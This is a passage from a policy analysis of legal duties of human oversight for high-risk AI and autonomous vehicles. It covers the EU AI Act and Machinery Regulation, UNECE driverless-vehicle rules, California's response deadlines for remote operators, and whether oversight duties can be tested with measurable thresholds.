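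The Omnibus obliges the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale, among others. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The Commission doesn't have to carry over the deployer's duties in Article 26 of the AI Act, so an employer's duty to provide competent supervisors for its robots would have to come from other law. The Machinery Regulation lets member states set their own rules to protect workers who use machines, as long as those rules don't require changes to the machines that conflict with the regulation.

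### Driverless vehicles and their remote staff

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN has adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. Its vehicle forum approved them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have a safety management system and present a safety case showing that their automated driving poses no unreasonable risk. Authorities can refuse approval if they find the case unconvincing.

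In a fully driverless car, no passenger has to take over, so the manufacturer must show that the car can cope by itself. Other designs rely on a "fallback user", who must be ready to drive. A drafting amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) refers to a person's gaze towards the area relevant to driving. As with lane-keeping systems, looking at that area does not prove that the person understands what is happening.

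How strictly authorities examine remote staff will depend partly on the evidence they ask for. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on this evidence, which the drafters expected to restructure and refine for a meeting in September 2026. A good safety case for a robotaxi would show how long remote staff take to answer, both on an ordinary day and during a city-wide failure.

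California has set specific deadlines for companies that operate driverless cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* gives 1 July as the start date for the emergency provisions. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also order driverless vehicles out of an area. According to Automotive Fleet, the company then has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave.

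An inspector can check both deadlines with a clock, and a company can use them to work out how many staff it needs. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times in about five hours. If each call had taken one person five minutes and the calls had arrived at random, a single person on the hotline would have kept about half the callers waiting longer than 30 seconds. With three people, little more than 1% of callers would have waited that long. Calls bunch together in real emergencies, so a prudent company would employ more than three.

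Neither deadline covers how quickly staff must respond when a car stops and signals for help. A company could answer the fire brigade's call within 30 seconds and still take half an hour to move the car. The two-minute limit applies to issuing the company's instruction, and a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* sets out the other duties. Remote drivers and assistants must meet standards for licences, permits and training, and companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that all manufacturers face stricter requirements for permits and safety cases. When public safety requires it, the DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet and where,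 how fast and in what weather its vehicles drive. It can therefore slow the vehicles or reduce their number when overseers can't keep up. To do this before an accident, it would also need to know how long requests for help wait for an answer.

### Can anyone test a duty of oversight?

Critics argue that such duties are too vague to enforce. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Article 14 relies on human oversight to reduce risk without any evidence that it works. That is too sweeping, since 55 of the 76 drivers in Volvo's experiment avoided the object. But the other 21 hit it, and Article 14 gives inspectors no figure for deciding whether that success rate is good enough. The problem extends to the technical requirements in Article 15, where *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike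 and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings. The postponement also supports the critics, because legislators accepted that companies would struggle to comply without more detailed standards.

The reply to the critics is that no single number would suit every machine. A five-second limit for human intervention would be needlessly strict for the water company's tank and far too long for a robot arm 5 centimetres from someone's hand. Sidley explains that the UN's technical regulation on automated driving uses a safety case instead of a single fixed measure of performance.

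This is a good argument against setting one number for all machines, but the law could still require a number for each. The AI Act may already do so. Under Article 9, testing must ensure that a high-risk system complies with the Act's technical requirements, which include human oversight, and the provider must set the metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance. A provider that relies on people to stop its system should therefore have to choose a figure, such as 99 successful stops within the available time in 100 realistic trials, and then meet it. This is an inference from Articles 9 and 14 read together, and the coming standards could adopt a weaker interpretation.

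The result of such a test would still depend on who takes part. If one attentive supervisor passes it with one machine, an inspector learns little about a night shift with forty machines. The provider should therefore test at the highest workload it intends to allow and state that limit in the instructions. Article 26 would then require a hospital to follow the limit. A warehouse using pallet vehicles would have the same duty only if national workplace law imposed it.
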